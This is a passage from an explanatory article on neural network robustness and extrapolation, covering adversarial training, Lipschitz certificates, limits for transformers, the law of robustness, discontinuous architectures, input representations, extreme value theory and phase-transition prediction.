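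Further progress by the same route seems likely to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues cite a model that reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million computer-generated pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend fitted to such models levels off at about 90%, and closing the gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

People may share some of the remaining fragility. Guy Gaziv and colleagues altered pictures to fool adversarially trained networks, then showed the altered pictures to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations changed people's answers too, but random changes of the same size did not. The total size of each alteration was at most 30, while two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130 on the same scale.

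In the comments on Davis's post, the writer Wei Dai objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. The developer has to specify which changes an attacker may make and know the correct label for each altered input. This is feasible for slightly altered photographs but much harder for other kinds of unfamiliar input. For instance, adding ring positions to KataGo's training did not protect it from new kinds of ring.

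### Straight or shallow

When the input of a smooth function changes by a small distance r, the output changes by at most

sr + cr²/2

where s is the slope at the starting point and c is the greatest curvature nearby. The response is nearly straight if the second term is small compared with the first, and shallow if the whole sum is small. With s = 2, c = 10 and r = 0.5, the limit is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. Removing all the curvature lowers it to 1, and going any lower requires a smaller slope.

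The apparent contradiction about linearity disappears when steepness is separated from curvature. In the example with 3,072 pixel values, the response is perfectly straight, but its small slopes add up to a large change. With weights of 0.005 instead of 0.1, the response would be just as straight, but the attack would move the output by only 0.46. Goodfellow and colleagues identified the danger of straight responses whose combined slope is steep, while the defences that favour linearity remove the additional danger of curvature.

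Shrinking every weight doesn't make a linear classifier more robust, however, because it shrinks the difference between the classes by the same factor. A robust classifier's output must stay nearly constant around each picture but differ between classes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot do both, whereas a network with hidden layers can. So some nonlinearity is necessary, preferably away from the data.

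Linearity close to the data also makes the worst small change to an input easy to find. When the loss is almost linear, one step along the gradient finds a change nearly as harmful as the worst, so adversarial training that takes little compute also protects against the others. One step can miss a much worse change nearby if the loss curves sharply, and the network may then look more robust than it is.

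In *Safe Deep Neural Networks*, Matoba (2024) developed a method for making networks more linear without degrading their performance. The method adds a training penalty for curvature relative to slope. A ReLU bends only at a single corner, so Matoba used a smooth activation function and let training adjust how sharply it bends. He proves that low curvature keeps a network's gradients stable when the input changes slightly, and that it is necessary for robustness to changes of limited total length. Low curvature isn't sufficient for robustness, since the classifier of 3s and 7s had linear scores and still failed. The penalty also discourages curvature without setting a maximum in advance.

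### A hard limit on the slope

A limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, K, does provide a guarantee. If a classifier's top score exceeds the next one by a margin m, no change to the input shorter than

m / (√2 × K)

can alter the label. The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The √2 allows for the two scores moving in opposite directions. This distance is called a certificate, and it takes only one ordinary run of the network to calculate.

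Slopes multiply from layer to layer, so if each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole network does too. Developers can achieve this with weight matrices that preserve lengths, as rotations do, followed by activation functions with slopes of at most 1.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's slope is limited. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The other network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a margin of only 0.34 was enough to certify that no change shorter than 0.24 could alter its classification.

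The best current results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, one of them classified 92.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. It classified 81.7% correctly with a certificate of at least 36/255 (about 0.14), and 55.8% with a certificate of at least three times that distance. On ImageNet, the largest network reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, whereas Bunzel puts the best ordinary accuracy of any undefended model at 91%.

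The certified figures cover much smaller changes than those for adversarial training, so the two can't be compared directly, even though the certified figures may look better. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over 3,072 values, is about two thirds of one brightness step per value. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the table allow eight steps per value, for a total length of up to 1.74, which is 12 times as long.

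Randomised smoothing can provide a similar guarantee for any classifier. It adds bell-curve noise to many copies of the input and returns the label predicted most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have shares p and q of the predictions, the top label stays the same within a distance of (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, that distance is 0.64. But estimating the shares requires running the network many times, so the guarantee is slow to compute, and because the shares are estimates, it holds only with high probability.

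A certificate also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier. In a demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, even though attacks within that distance could fool the network. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified distance too large.

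### Limits for transformers

There is no limit on how steeply the output of a transformer's attention can change with its input. Suppose three tokens have the values x, a and −a, and the first attends to each of them with a weight proportional to e raised to the product of its own value and that token's value. At x = 0, the slope of the weighted average with respect to x is (1 + 2a²)/3, which grows without limit as a increases. It is 67 when a = 10 and about 6,667 when a = 100. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that the problem arises when there is no limit on the size of the inputs.

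*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) replaced the parts of a transformer that had no Lipschitz bound and restricted the weights after every training step. A small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text correctly. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. The researchers had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴ to match the ordinary transformer, and a bound that large is useless as a guarantee.

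The true constant may be far smaller than 10²⁶⁴, because the calculation multiplies worst cases that probably never occur together. The largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The restricted models also trained stably without the usual rescaling layers, while the same design without weight limits did not.

Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attacks only on a small image classifier. With a limit of 15.2, it matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary network with a limit of 7,618.8, and its accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer yet has certificates as large as those of the best convolutional image networks.

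For text, a limit on how much a model's output can change when the embeddings shift slightly is also hard to interpret, because users can only replace, add or remove whole tokens. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead measure distance by the number of such edits, so a certificate covers a certain number of them.

### Perfect scores and unstable answers

A network can have low error on its training and test data and still be unstable. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves this for networks with ReLU-like units and a final threshold that turns a score into one of two labels. For infinitely many data distributions, there is a network with zero training and validation error, but for nearly half of the examples, almost any small change to the input changes its answer.

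For M examples and any q between 0 and 1/2, the network is unstable on at least a share 1/2 − q of them, with probability at least

1 − exp(−2q²M)

With 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, the network has a more than 99.9% chance of being unstable on at least 4,800 of them. For each of these examples, a small random change alters the label with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, fewer than one in a million random changes would leave the label unchanged. The two classes are a fixed distance apart, so the instability does not come from the classes touching.

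In the proof, the network's boundary is the surface of a cube, and nearly half of the examples sit exactly on its corners. The network counts the surface as part of the cube, so it labels these examples correctly. A small random change keeps a corner point inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inwards, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ.

Moving the faces slightly outwards gives a stable network with the same design and the same zero error. Its parameters can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network, because dividing all the scores by a large number shrinks the difference between the parameters without changing any label. An ordinary loss that depends only on the labels has the same value for both networks.

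Dividing the scores by a large enough constant also makes the Lipschitz constant before the threshold arbitrarily small, so a low slope does not prevent the instability. This is consistent with the certificate formula, because the margin at a corner is zero, which makes the certificate zero too. Training has to enlarge the margin as well as limit the slope.

The theorem proves that such unstable networks exist, but not that gradient descent tends to find them. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could help because it tests points around each example, though checking all of them may be impractical in many dimensions. They also prove that a network can be stable on all its training and validation data but still unstable on a future input. A Lipschitz-limited network can at least compute a certificate for each new input.

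### Why smooth fits need large networks

Even with suitable training, a network may be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of a network with p parameters that fits n examples with d inputs each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

√(nd/p)

With about as many parameters as examples, the limit is √d. Lowering it to about 1 takes nd parameters, d times as many. For 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the limit falls from 28 with 60,000 parameters to 1 with 47 million.

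The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under it, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Suppose each label is randomly −1 or +1. A fixed function of this kind can't be near −1 on a large share of inputs and near +1 on another large share, so at least one of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the examples have that rare value as their label, so the chance of fitting all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

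If a network can represent N clearly different functions by adjusting its parameters, the chance that any of them fits is at most N × exp(−nd/L²). For a fit to be likely, N must therefore be at least about exp(nd/L²). With p parameters of reasonable size, N is roughly exp(p), so p must be at least nd/L², or equivalently L must be at least √(nd/p).

The law applies only if the labels contain some noise and the network fits them so closely that it memorises some of that noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid the need for a large network. The parameters must also be limited in size, because the law can fail for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

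Later papers have changed these conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for two-layer ReLU networks without limiting the weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that a condition weaker than the original isoperimetry assumption can be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to the losses commonly used for classification. However, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that nd parameters are not always necessary for data without isoperimetry.

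Applying the law to real pictures takes a lot of guesswork, because pictures vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust digit classifiers need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet they estimate 10 billion to 100 billion, more than the 2 billion in the largest LipNeXt model. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative. The law also gives only a minimum size, so a larger network could still be fragile.

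The law is also relevant to an older disagreement between two AI safety researchers, which Davis recounts. In 2018, Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every small variation of a picture correctly takes a larger network than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a powerful search to keep finding errors. The law supports Christiano's guess about network size but doesn't settle whether adversarial training would work.

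### Stable and still wrong

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mislabels a picture, a large certificate means that it gives the same wrong label to every similar picture. Stability is usually desirable near a correctly labelled training example, because the correct label rarely changes within such a small distance. Far from the training data, there may be no correct answer nearby to preserve.

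A slope limit can guarantee an error outside the training range. Suppose a network learns x² between −3 and 3, with a Lipschitz constant (maximum slope) of 6, which is the curve's steepest slope in that range. If its output at 3 is correct, its output at 10 can be at most 9 + 6 × 7 = 51. The correct answer is 100, so the error is at least 49. The FourCastNet model trained without strong cyclones made a similar underestimate, predicting moderate storms in place of Category 5 ones.

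For a ReLU classifier, certificates can grow with distance from the data. Along almost every ray, one class's lead over the others eventually grows linearly. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the lead is about 50 at a distance of 100, and the certificate is about 35. A meaningless input could therefore get a far larger certificate than the real photograph's 0.24. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits this growth, but many other kinds of input have no fixed range.

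Radial basis function networks, which respond only to inputs near particular points, avoid this problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one, it got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on normal digits. However, responding only near those points also makes such networks generalise poorly. When the researchers tried deeper versions, every network that was nonlinear enough to resist the attacks also had a high error on its training data.

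## Can a different architecture or input representation handle gaps and jumps?

Limiting a network's slope does not help when the correct answer jumps, or when it continues beyond the data along a curve the network cannot follow. A designer can instead change the functions the network can compute or the numbers it receives as input. Either change adds an assumption that the training examples cannot supply.

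### Building in a break

The first models of artificial neurons, in the 1940s, used a step function, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. A step can represent a jump exactly, but gradient descent cannot train it because the step is flat on both sides of the threshold. A tiny change in the weights changes almost no outputs, so the gradient is zero.

Della Santa and Pieraccini (2023), in *Discontinuous Neural Networks and Discontinuity Learning*, bring the step back in a form that gradient descent can partly train. If z is the weighted sum that enters a unit, the unit outputs

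f(z) + ε × H(z)

where f is an ordinary activation function, H is the step, and ε is an adjustable jump size. Raising ε by 0.1 raises the unit's output by 0.1 for every example with z above zero, so ε has a usable gradient.

The position of the jump is harder to learn. Suppose a unit correctly adds 83 to the predicted density of water, but switches on at 5 °C instead of 0 °C. At 2 °C the prediction is 83 too low, but moving the threshold from 5 °C to 4.9 °C doesn't change that prediction, so the step contributes no gradient for adjusting the threshold. The weights that set the threshold get a gradient only through the continuous part, f.

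Kratsios and Zamanlooy use one ordinary network for each piece of the function and a classifier that predicts which piece an input belongs to. A discontinuous unit passes on a network's output if the classifier's score for that network's piece is above a threshold, and blocks it otherwise. They train the networks and the classifier separately and connect them only to make predictions, so they never send gradients through the discontinuous unit.

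Every continuous network has an error of half the jump. A built-in switch can remove this error, but only if it is in exactly the right place. If the switch is at 0.01 °C instead of 0 °C, the predicted density between those temperatures is wrong by the full jump of 83. Kratsios and Zamanlooy therefore define a measure of closeness suited to functions made of pieces. They prove that, by this measure, their networks can approximate any function made of a finite number of continuous pieces, and that ordinary networks cannot.

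The classifier has to be trained on examples labelled by piece. *Cluster, Classify, Regress* (Bernholdt, Cianciosa and colleagues, 2019) gets these labels from the data by grouping the examples by input and output together. It then trains a classifier to predict the group from the input alone, and fits a separate model to each group. One test used a function equal to x + 1 below zero and x from zero upwards, for inputs between −1 and 1. The outputs run from 0 to 1 on both sides of the jump, so the outputs alone look like a single group. Plotted against the inputs, they form two separate lines, and the method found both.

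The grouping fails if a jump shrinks to nothing partway across the input space, because the two sides then join up. The researchers handled such cases by using many more groups than there were pieces. They also suggest taking new measurements where the classifier is least certain. With one input and a single jump somewhere in a gap of 10 °C, ten measurements, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, would narrow the jump's location to about 0.01 °C. If nobody can measure inside the gap, the method cannot find the jump.

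A network can also stay continuous while a robot's actions jump, if the network scores the possible actions and the robot takes the one with the highest score. For example, let x be the robot's position to the right of an obstacle's centre, and let a be a steering action between −1 (left) and +1 (right). If the score is x × a, it changes gradually with x, but the chosen action jumps from −1 to +1 as x passes zero. Training only has to raise the scores of demonstrated actions and lower those of others, so it needs no gradient through the choice. When half of the demonstrators go each way, both directions can score highly while the middle scores badly, so the robot avoids steering into the obstacle. However, the robot has to search through the possible actions at every step, and near x = 0, a slight error in the measured position can make it keep switching between left and right.

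### Changing the coordinates

Some jumps exist only in the numbers that describe a problem. A compass bearing drops from 359° to 0° as an object turns by one degree, so a network that predicts bearings has to reproduce a jump even though the object turns smoothly. If the network predicts the cosine and sine of the bearing instead, the two bearings become (0.9998, −0.0175) and (1, 0), which are close together.

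Engineers often describe a three-dimensional orientation with a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Every orientation has two quaternions with opposite signs, and any rule for choosing one produces a jump somewhere. Using the directions of two of the object's own axes avoids the jump and takes six numbers. But a network's six outputs won't usually describe perpendicular axes of length 1, so the program has to correct them afterwards.

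Sines and cosines also help when the input repeats. Aguilar and colleagues gave their network sin x and cos x in place of x to continue the sine beyond the training range, which cut its error in that range to 0.3%. Adding 2π to x leaves both numbers unchanged, so every input in the unseen range became identical to one in the training range. This was an easy case because the network received the correct answer, sin x, as an input.

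In a harder test, models had to label each position in a sequence, with the labels taken from a random table that repeated after a fixed number of positions. Three kinds of sequence model, including a transformer, had average errors of at most about 0.2% at positions beyond those in training when their input included the sine and cosine for exactly that cycle. The error was typically 98% or 99%, close to guessing, when they instead used the sine-based position codes common in transformers. Some models could adjust the frequencies during training, but gradient descent did not reliably find the right one.

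The designer therefore has to know the cycle, and a mistake may not show up in the training data. In a test with several repeating inputs, a frequency that was wrong by 10% gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for untransformed inputs. Inside the range, the wrong frequency fitted slightly better than the right one. In another test, transforming only some of four linked inputs was worse than transforming none. Even with the right coordinates, the researchers estimate that d repeating inputs require roughly 4^d examples, or about a million for ten inputs.

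Logarithms can turn a curve into a straight line. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from its star, divided by the star's mass. The logarithm of the period is therefore a weighted sum of the logarithms of distance and mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets orbiting within half the Earth–Sun distance and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and nearly recovered the law's exponents. A neural network had an error of 79.0% with the original numbers and 60.9% with the logarithms. The model still had to continue the line correctly beyond the training range, because logarithms don't map distant inputs back into that range as sines do.

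A useful input representation doesn't always require detailed knowledge of how the data varies. A network that learned to detect tumours from three hospitals' tissue images had an AUROC of 0.754 on images from a fourth hospital, which stained its samples differently. Correcting the colours with a physical model of the dyes raised this to 0.984, but standardising each image's colour channels did just as well, at 0.987.

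Pretraining can also build an assumption into a model. In TimesFM, a general forecasting model, it built in the assumption that the curve repeats. TimesFM continued the sine with an error of only 8.9% and no special inputs. When the data came from the ninth-degree polynomial that resembles a sine inside the training range, it made almost the same repeating forecast, with an error of 99.8%.

### Building the task into the network

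A graph network represents a problem as linked nodes and works in rounds. In each round, a small network processes information from each node's neighbours, and a fixed operation, usually a sum, combines the results. Researchers had found that some graph networks worked on graphs much larger than those in their training data, even though the small networks inside them were ordinary ReLU networks.

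Xu and colleagues explain this with the problem of finding shortest paths. A standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates each node's distance from the start:

new distance = the minimum, over all neighbours, of (neighbour's distance + length of the link)

If one neighbour is 3 away with a link of length 4, and another is 5 away with a link of length 1, the new distance is min(7, 6) = 6. When the graph network takes the minimum of its results, the small network inside it only has to learn addition. Addition is linear, and a ReLU network can extrapolate linear functions if its training data are varied enough. If the graph network sums its results instead, the small network has to learn a nonlinear function to produce the minimum, and this fails outside the training range.

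The experiments supported this explanation. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better than those with sums on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, shapes and link lengths, although the choice mattered much less inside the training range. Xu and colleagues also prove that a network with a built-in maximum can extrapolate on the related task of finding the largest number of links at any node, provided the training graphs vary enough. If every training graph is a ring, every node has two links, and the network cannot learn what happens when that number changes.

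Xu and colleagues also trained networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity. The networks failed on unfamiliar masses and distances when they received only each object's mass, position and velocity. They did better when each link also carried the other object's mass times the displacement towards it, divided by the cube of the distance. This added input contains no new measurements, but it is Newton's law of gravity apart from a constant, so the networks only had to add up the pulls and scale the total. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right operation usually takes expert knowledge or an extensive search through designs.

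A much larger study suggests that architecture can matter more than the amount of training. Delétang and colleagues, as cited by Rocha and colleagues, studied 20,910 models and found that the class of architecture predicted success on inputs longer than those in training. In some cases, no amount of data or training time produced any useful generalisation, even though the models had enough capacity. Limited memory is one reason to expect this. Reversing a list requires storing all of it, so a network with room for 20 symbols cannot reverse 100. A network with a stack, a memory that grows as needed, can use the same procedure at any length.

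### Continuing a trend in the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, assumes less about how the data arise. For most familiar distributions, values above a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves. The probability that a value exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds it at all, is about

(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale and γ sets how heavy the tail is. (When γ is zero, this becomes e^(−y/σ).) Suppose rain exceeds 50 millimetres on 1% of days, and σ is 10. The amount exceeded on one day in 10,000 is then about 80 millimetres if γ is −0.2, 96 if it is 0, and 126 if it is 0.2. The answer depends heavily on γ, which statisticians have to estimate from only the largest observations.

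*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews ways of combining this formula with machine learning. In one approach, a neural network or another flexible model uses the day's conditions to predict a moderately high level of rain, for which data are plentiful. A second model predicts σ and γ for those conditions, and the formula then extrapolates to rarer amounts.

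That approach handles extreme outputs. Extreme inputs need other assumptions:

- **Direction is enough.** If the mix of directions settles down as inputs get larger, the best label for a very large input depends only on its direction. A classifier can then learn from the directions of the largest training inputs.
- **Noise enters before the function.** If the output is f(x + noise), measurements at x = 3 with noise of up to 0.5 already contain information about f up to 3.5. A method called engression uses this to extrapolate. Noise added to the output would reveal nothing beyond 3.
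- **Derivatives stay within their observed limits.** For x² between −3 and 3, the second derivative is 2. If it never exceeds 2 in size, the value at 10 must be between 2 and 100. The correct answer, 100, is just inside. Limiting the slope to its observed maximum would exclude it, as the Lipschitz limit did.
- **The tails have a simple relationship.** Another method rescales the input and output so that both follow the same standard distribution. In many cases, the typical rescaled output is then close to a straight line for large inputs.

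These methods can estimate their parameters from data, but people choose the assumptions. The tail formula also assumes that the process that produces the data stays the same. It can use records of weaker storms to describe a rare storm in today's climate, but the distribution of storms in a warmer climate may have a different tail.

### Predicting an unseen phase

A jump or sharp bend in one quantity may come from another quantity that changes smoothly. In a simple model of a magnet, the energy at temperature T and magnetisation m is

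(T − T₀)m² + m⁴

where T₀ is the critical temperature. Above T₀, the energy is lowest at m = 0. Below it, there are two lowest points, at m = ±√((T₀ − T)/2), and the magnet settles into one of them. The magnetisation bends sharply away from zero at T₀, although the energy formula is the same polynomial on both sides. A model that learns the energy from warm magnets can therefore predict what cold ones will do.

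Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) tested this on five systems in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*. They trained each method and chose its settings using only one side of a transition, then tested it on the other. Besides polynomials and neural networks, they used Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training examples. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the correct values' standard deviation.

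| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Mixture of two substances | 2.4% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| Electron interacting with a crystal | 3.5% | 2.3% | 39.5% |
| Measurements of a superconductor | 11.9% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The network did best on the heated fluid because its output happened to level off below the transition, where the fluid is motionless and its temperature profile no longer depends on the strength of heating. Even so, the network misplaced the transition by 10.8%, compared with 5.0% for the polynomial. Four other neural designs, including one with physical constraints, also failed to recover the unseen phases.

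Wei and colleagues also bound the error in advance. They assume that the difference between the prediction and the truth belongs to a known class of functions, then find the function in that class whose average square grows most from the training region to the test region. The ratio of that function's test average to its training average is an upper limit on how much the mean squared error can grow. Calculating this limit requires only the inputs, not correct answers from the unseen phase.

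Suppose training covers 0 to 1 and testing covers 1 to 2. If the error is a straight line, its mean square can be at most 13.9 times as large in testing as in training. The limit rises to about 254 if the error can be any quadratic, and there is no limit if it can be any function. For a fixed class of polynomials, the limit also grows as the training region moves away from the transition, but only as a power of the distance.

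The calculated limits held in all five systems, but the proof fully covers only the magnet, because its true energy is exactly a polynomial. For the other four, the researchers assumed that a simple function would be close enough because the quantities are smooth. The tests also covered only transitions that begin gradually, unlike the freezing of water, where density itself jumps.

### Does the representation have to be exact?

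Rocha and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and the ways they combine must match those of the real process for every permitted input. The formula x² meets this test for a squared quantity, but a chain of straight line segments doesn't, however closely it fits the training data.

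The same idea applies to relationships between things. A program containing the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" can apply it to someone new, but a model that stores a separate trained vector for every person can't, because the new person has no trained vector. In one system, gradient descent helped find such a program from examples with the integers 0 to 6, and the program worked for integers of any size.

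A computation can be exact without producing a discrete answer. For example, combining known probabilities by the rules of probability is exact, even though the result can be a number like 0.37. Rounding a neural network's output to yes or no does not make it exact, because the boundary between the two answers is still an approximation fitted to data.

Most systems mix exact and fitted parts, so Rocha and colleagues add the rule that each quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to compute it, but not of parts used only for other quantities. This explains why their ensemble for 1/r², which had the calculation of r built in, stayed accurate at unseen angles but failed at unseen distances. Its fitted part received the distance but not the angle.

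The rule also distinguishes between properties of a single prediction. A Hamiltonian network learns a formula for a system's energy, then uses the equations of mechanics to compute the motion from it. Those equations keep the learned energy constant, but if the formula is wrong, the predicted motion is wrong too.

Errors from fitted parts can build up when one feeds into the next. If each of n stages adds an error of at most ε and multiplies earlier errors by at most L, the total is at most

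ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

With ε = 0.0001 and 20 stages, the limit is about 0.66 if L is 1.5, 0.002 if L is 1, and below 0.0002 if L is 0.5. Approximations therefore don't have to get worse in a long calculation, but they can when the stages magnify differences.

Whether the claim as a whole is right depends on what generalising means. If it means staying correct at any distance from the data, then it requires, almost by definition, a representation that matches the process. But the phase-transition results are evidence against the claim if predictions only need to be accurate enough to be useful over a limited distance. Four of the five systems did not match the assumed class exactly, yet the polynomials predicted them with errors of 2% to 12%.

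Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion isn't a theorem and list results that would refute it. One is a fitted model that matches a suitable process exactly, not just approximately, even when an opponent chooses the new inputs. Another is steady improvement outside the training range as data or parameters increase, for a process that the network cannot represent exactly. Adcock and colleagues' networks come closer to meeting that second condition, since they kept improving outside their training range as examples were added, but a finite experiment cannot show that the improvement would continue.

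The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that exact representations help most when a task requires precision or many steps. Rocha and colleagues cite an experiment on ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles, that trained the same architecture either to write a program or to predict the answer directly. Writing programs worked better on puzzles that required precise calculations and combinations of ideas, while direct prediction worked better on puzzles that relied on vaguer perception.

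### Finding the structure automatically

In most of these successes, a person supplied the structure. Symbolic search instead tries to find the structure by testing combinations of basic operations against the data. The program that recovered the radial chirp did so only when people had included sine among those operations. Without sine, its statistical test still ranked one wrong formula clearly ahead of the rest, so a clear winner did not show that the right operation was available.

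The number of candidates in a search also grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible operations at each step, there are 10¹² sequences of 12 steps. If someone can divide the problem into three stages of four steps and check each stage separately, only 30,000 candidates remain. Choosing that division requires knowledge about the problem, and a wrong division can prevent the search from finding the correct answer.

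Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, have a network learn how one task changes into another. For example, a model with data on cannon shots at speeds between 30 and 60 may need to predict a shot at 65. It starts from the shot at 60 and applies the effect of adding 5, which it has learned from other pairs of shots. The starting shot and the change are both familiar, so only their combination is new.

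This reduced the mean squared error on unfamiliar quadratic functions from about 120,000 to 733, but only from 1.25 to 0.80 on exponentials. The researchers also fine-tuned language models to decide whether a hidden set of positions in a list contained an odd or even number of ones. The hidden sets had two to five positions in training and six in testing. Accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 52.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 50% for guessing. It reached 100% when the researchers supplied the right familiar task to start from. The model could therefore apply the change, but often failed to find the right starting task. For tasks like this, the training data also had to include how the tasks were related. Ousherovitch and Wang describe learning those relationships from scratch as an open challenge.
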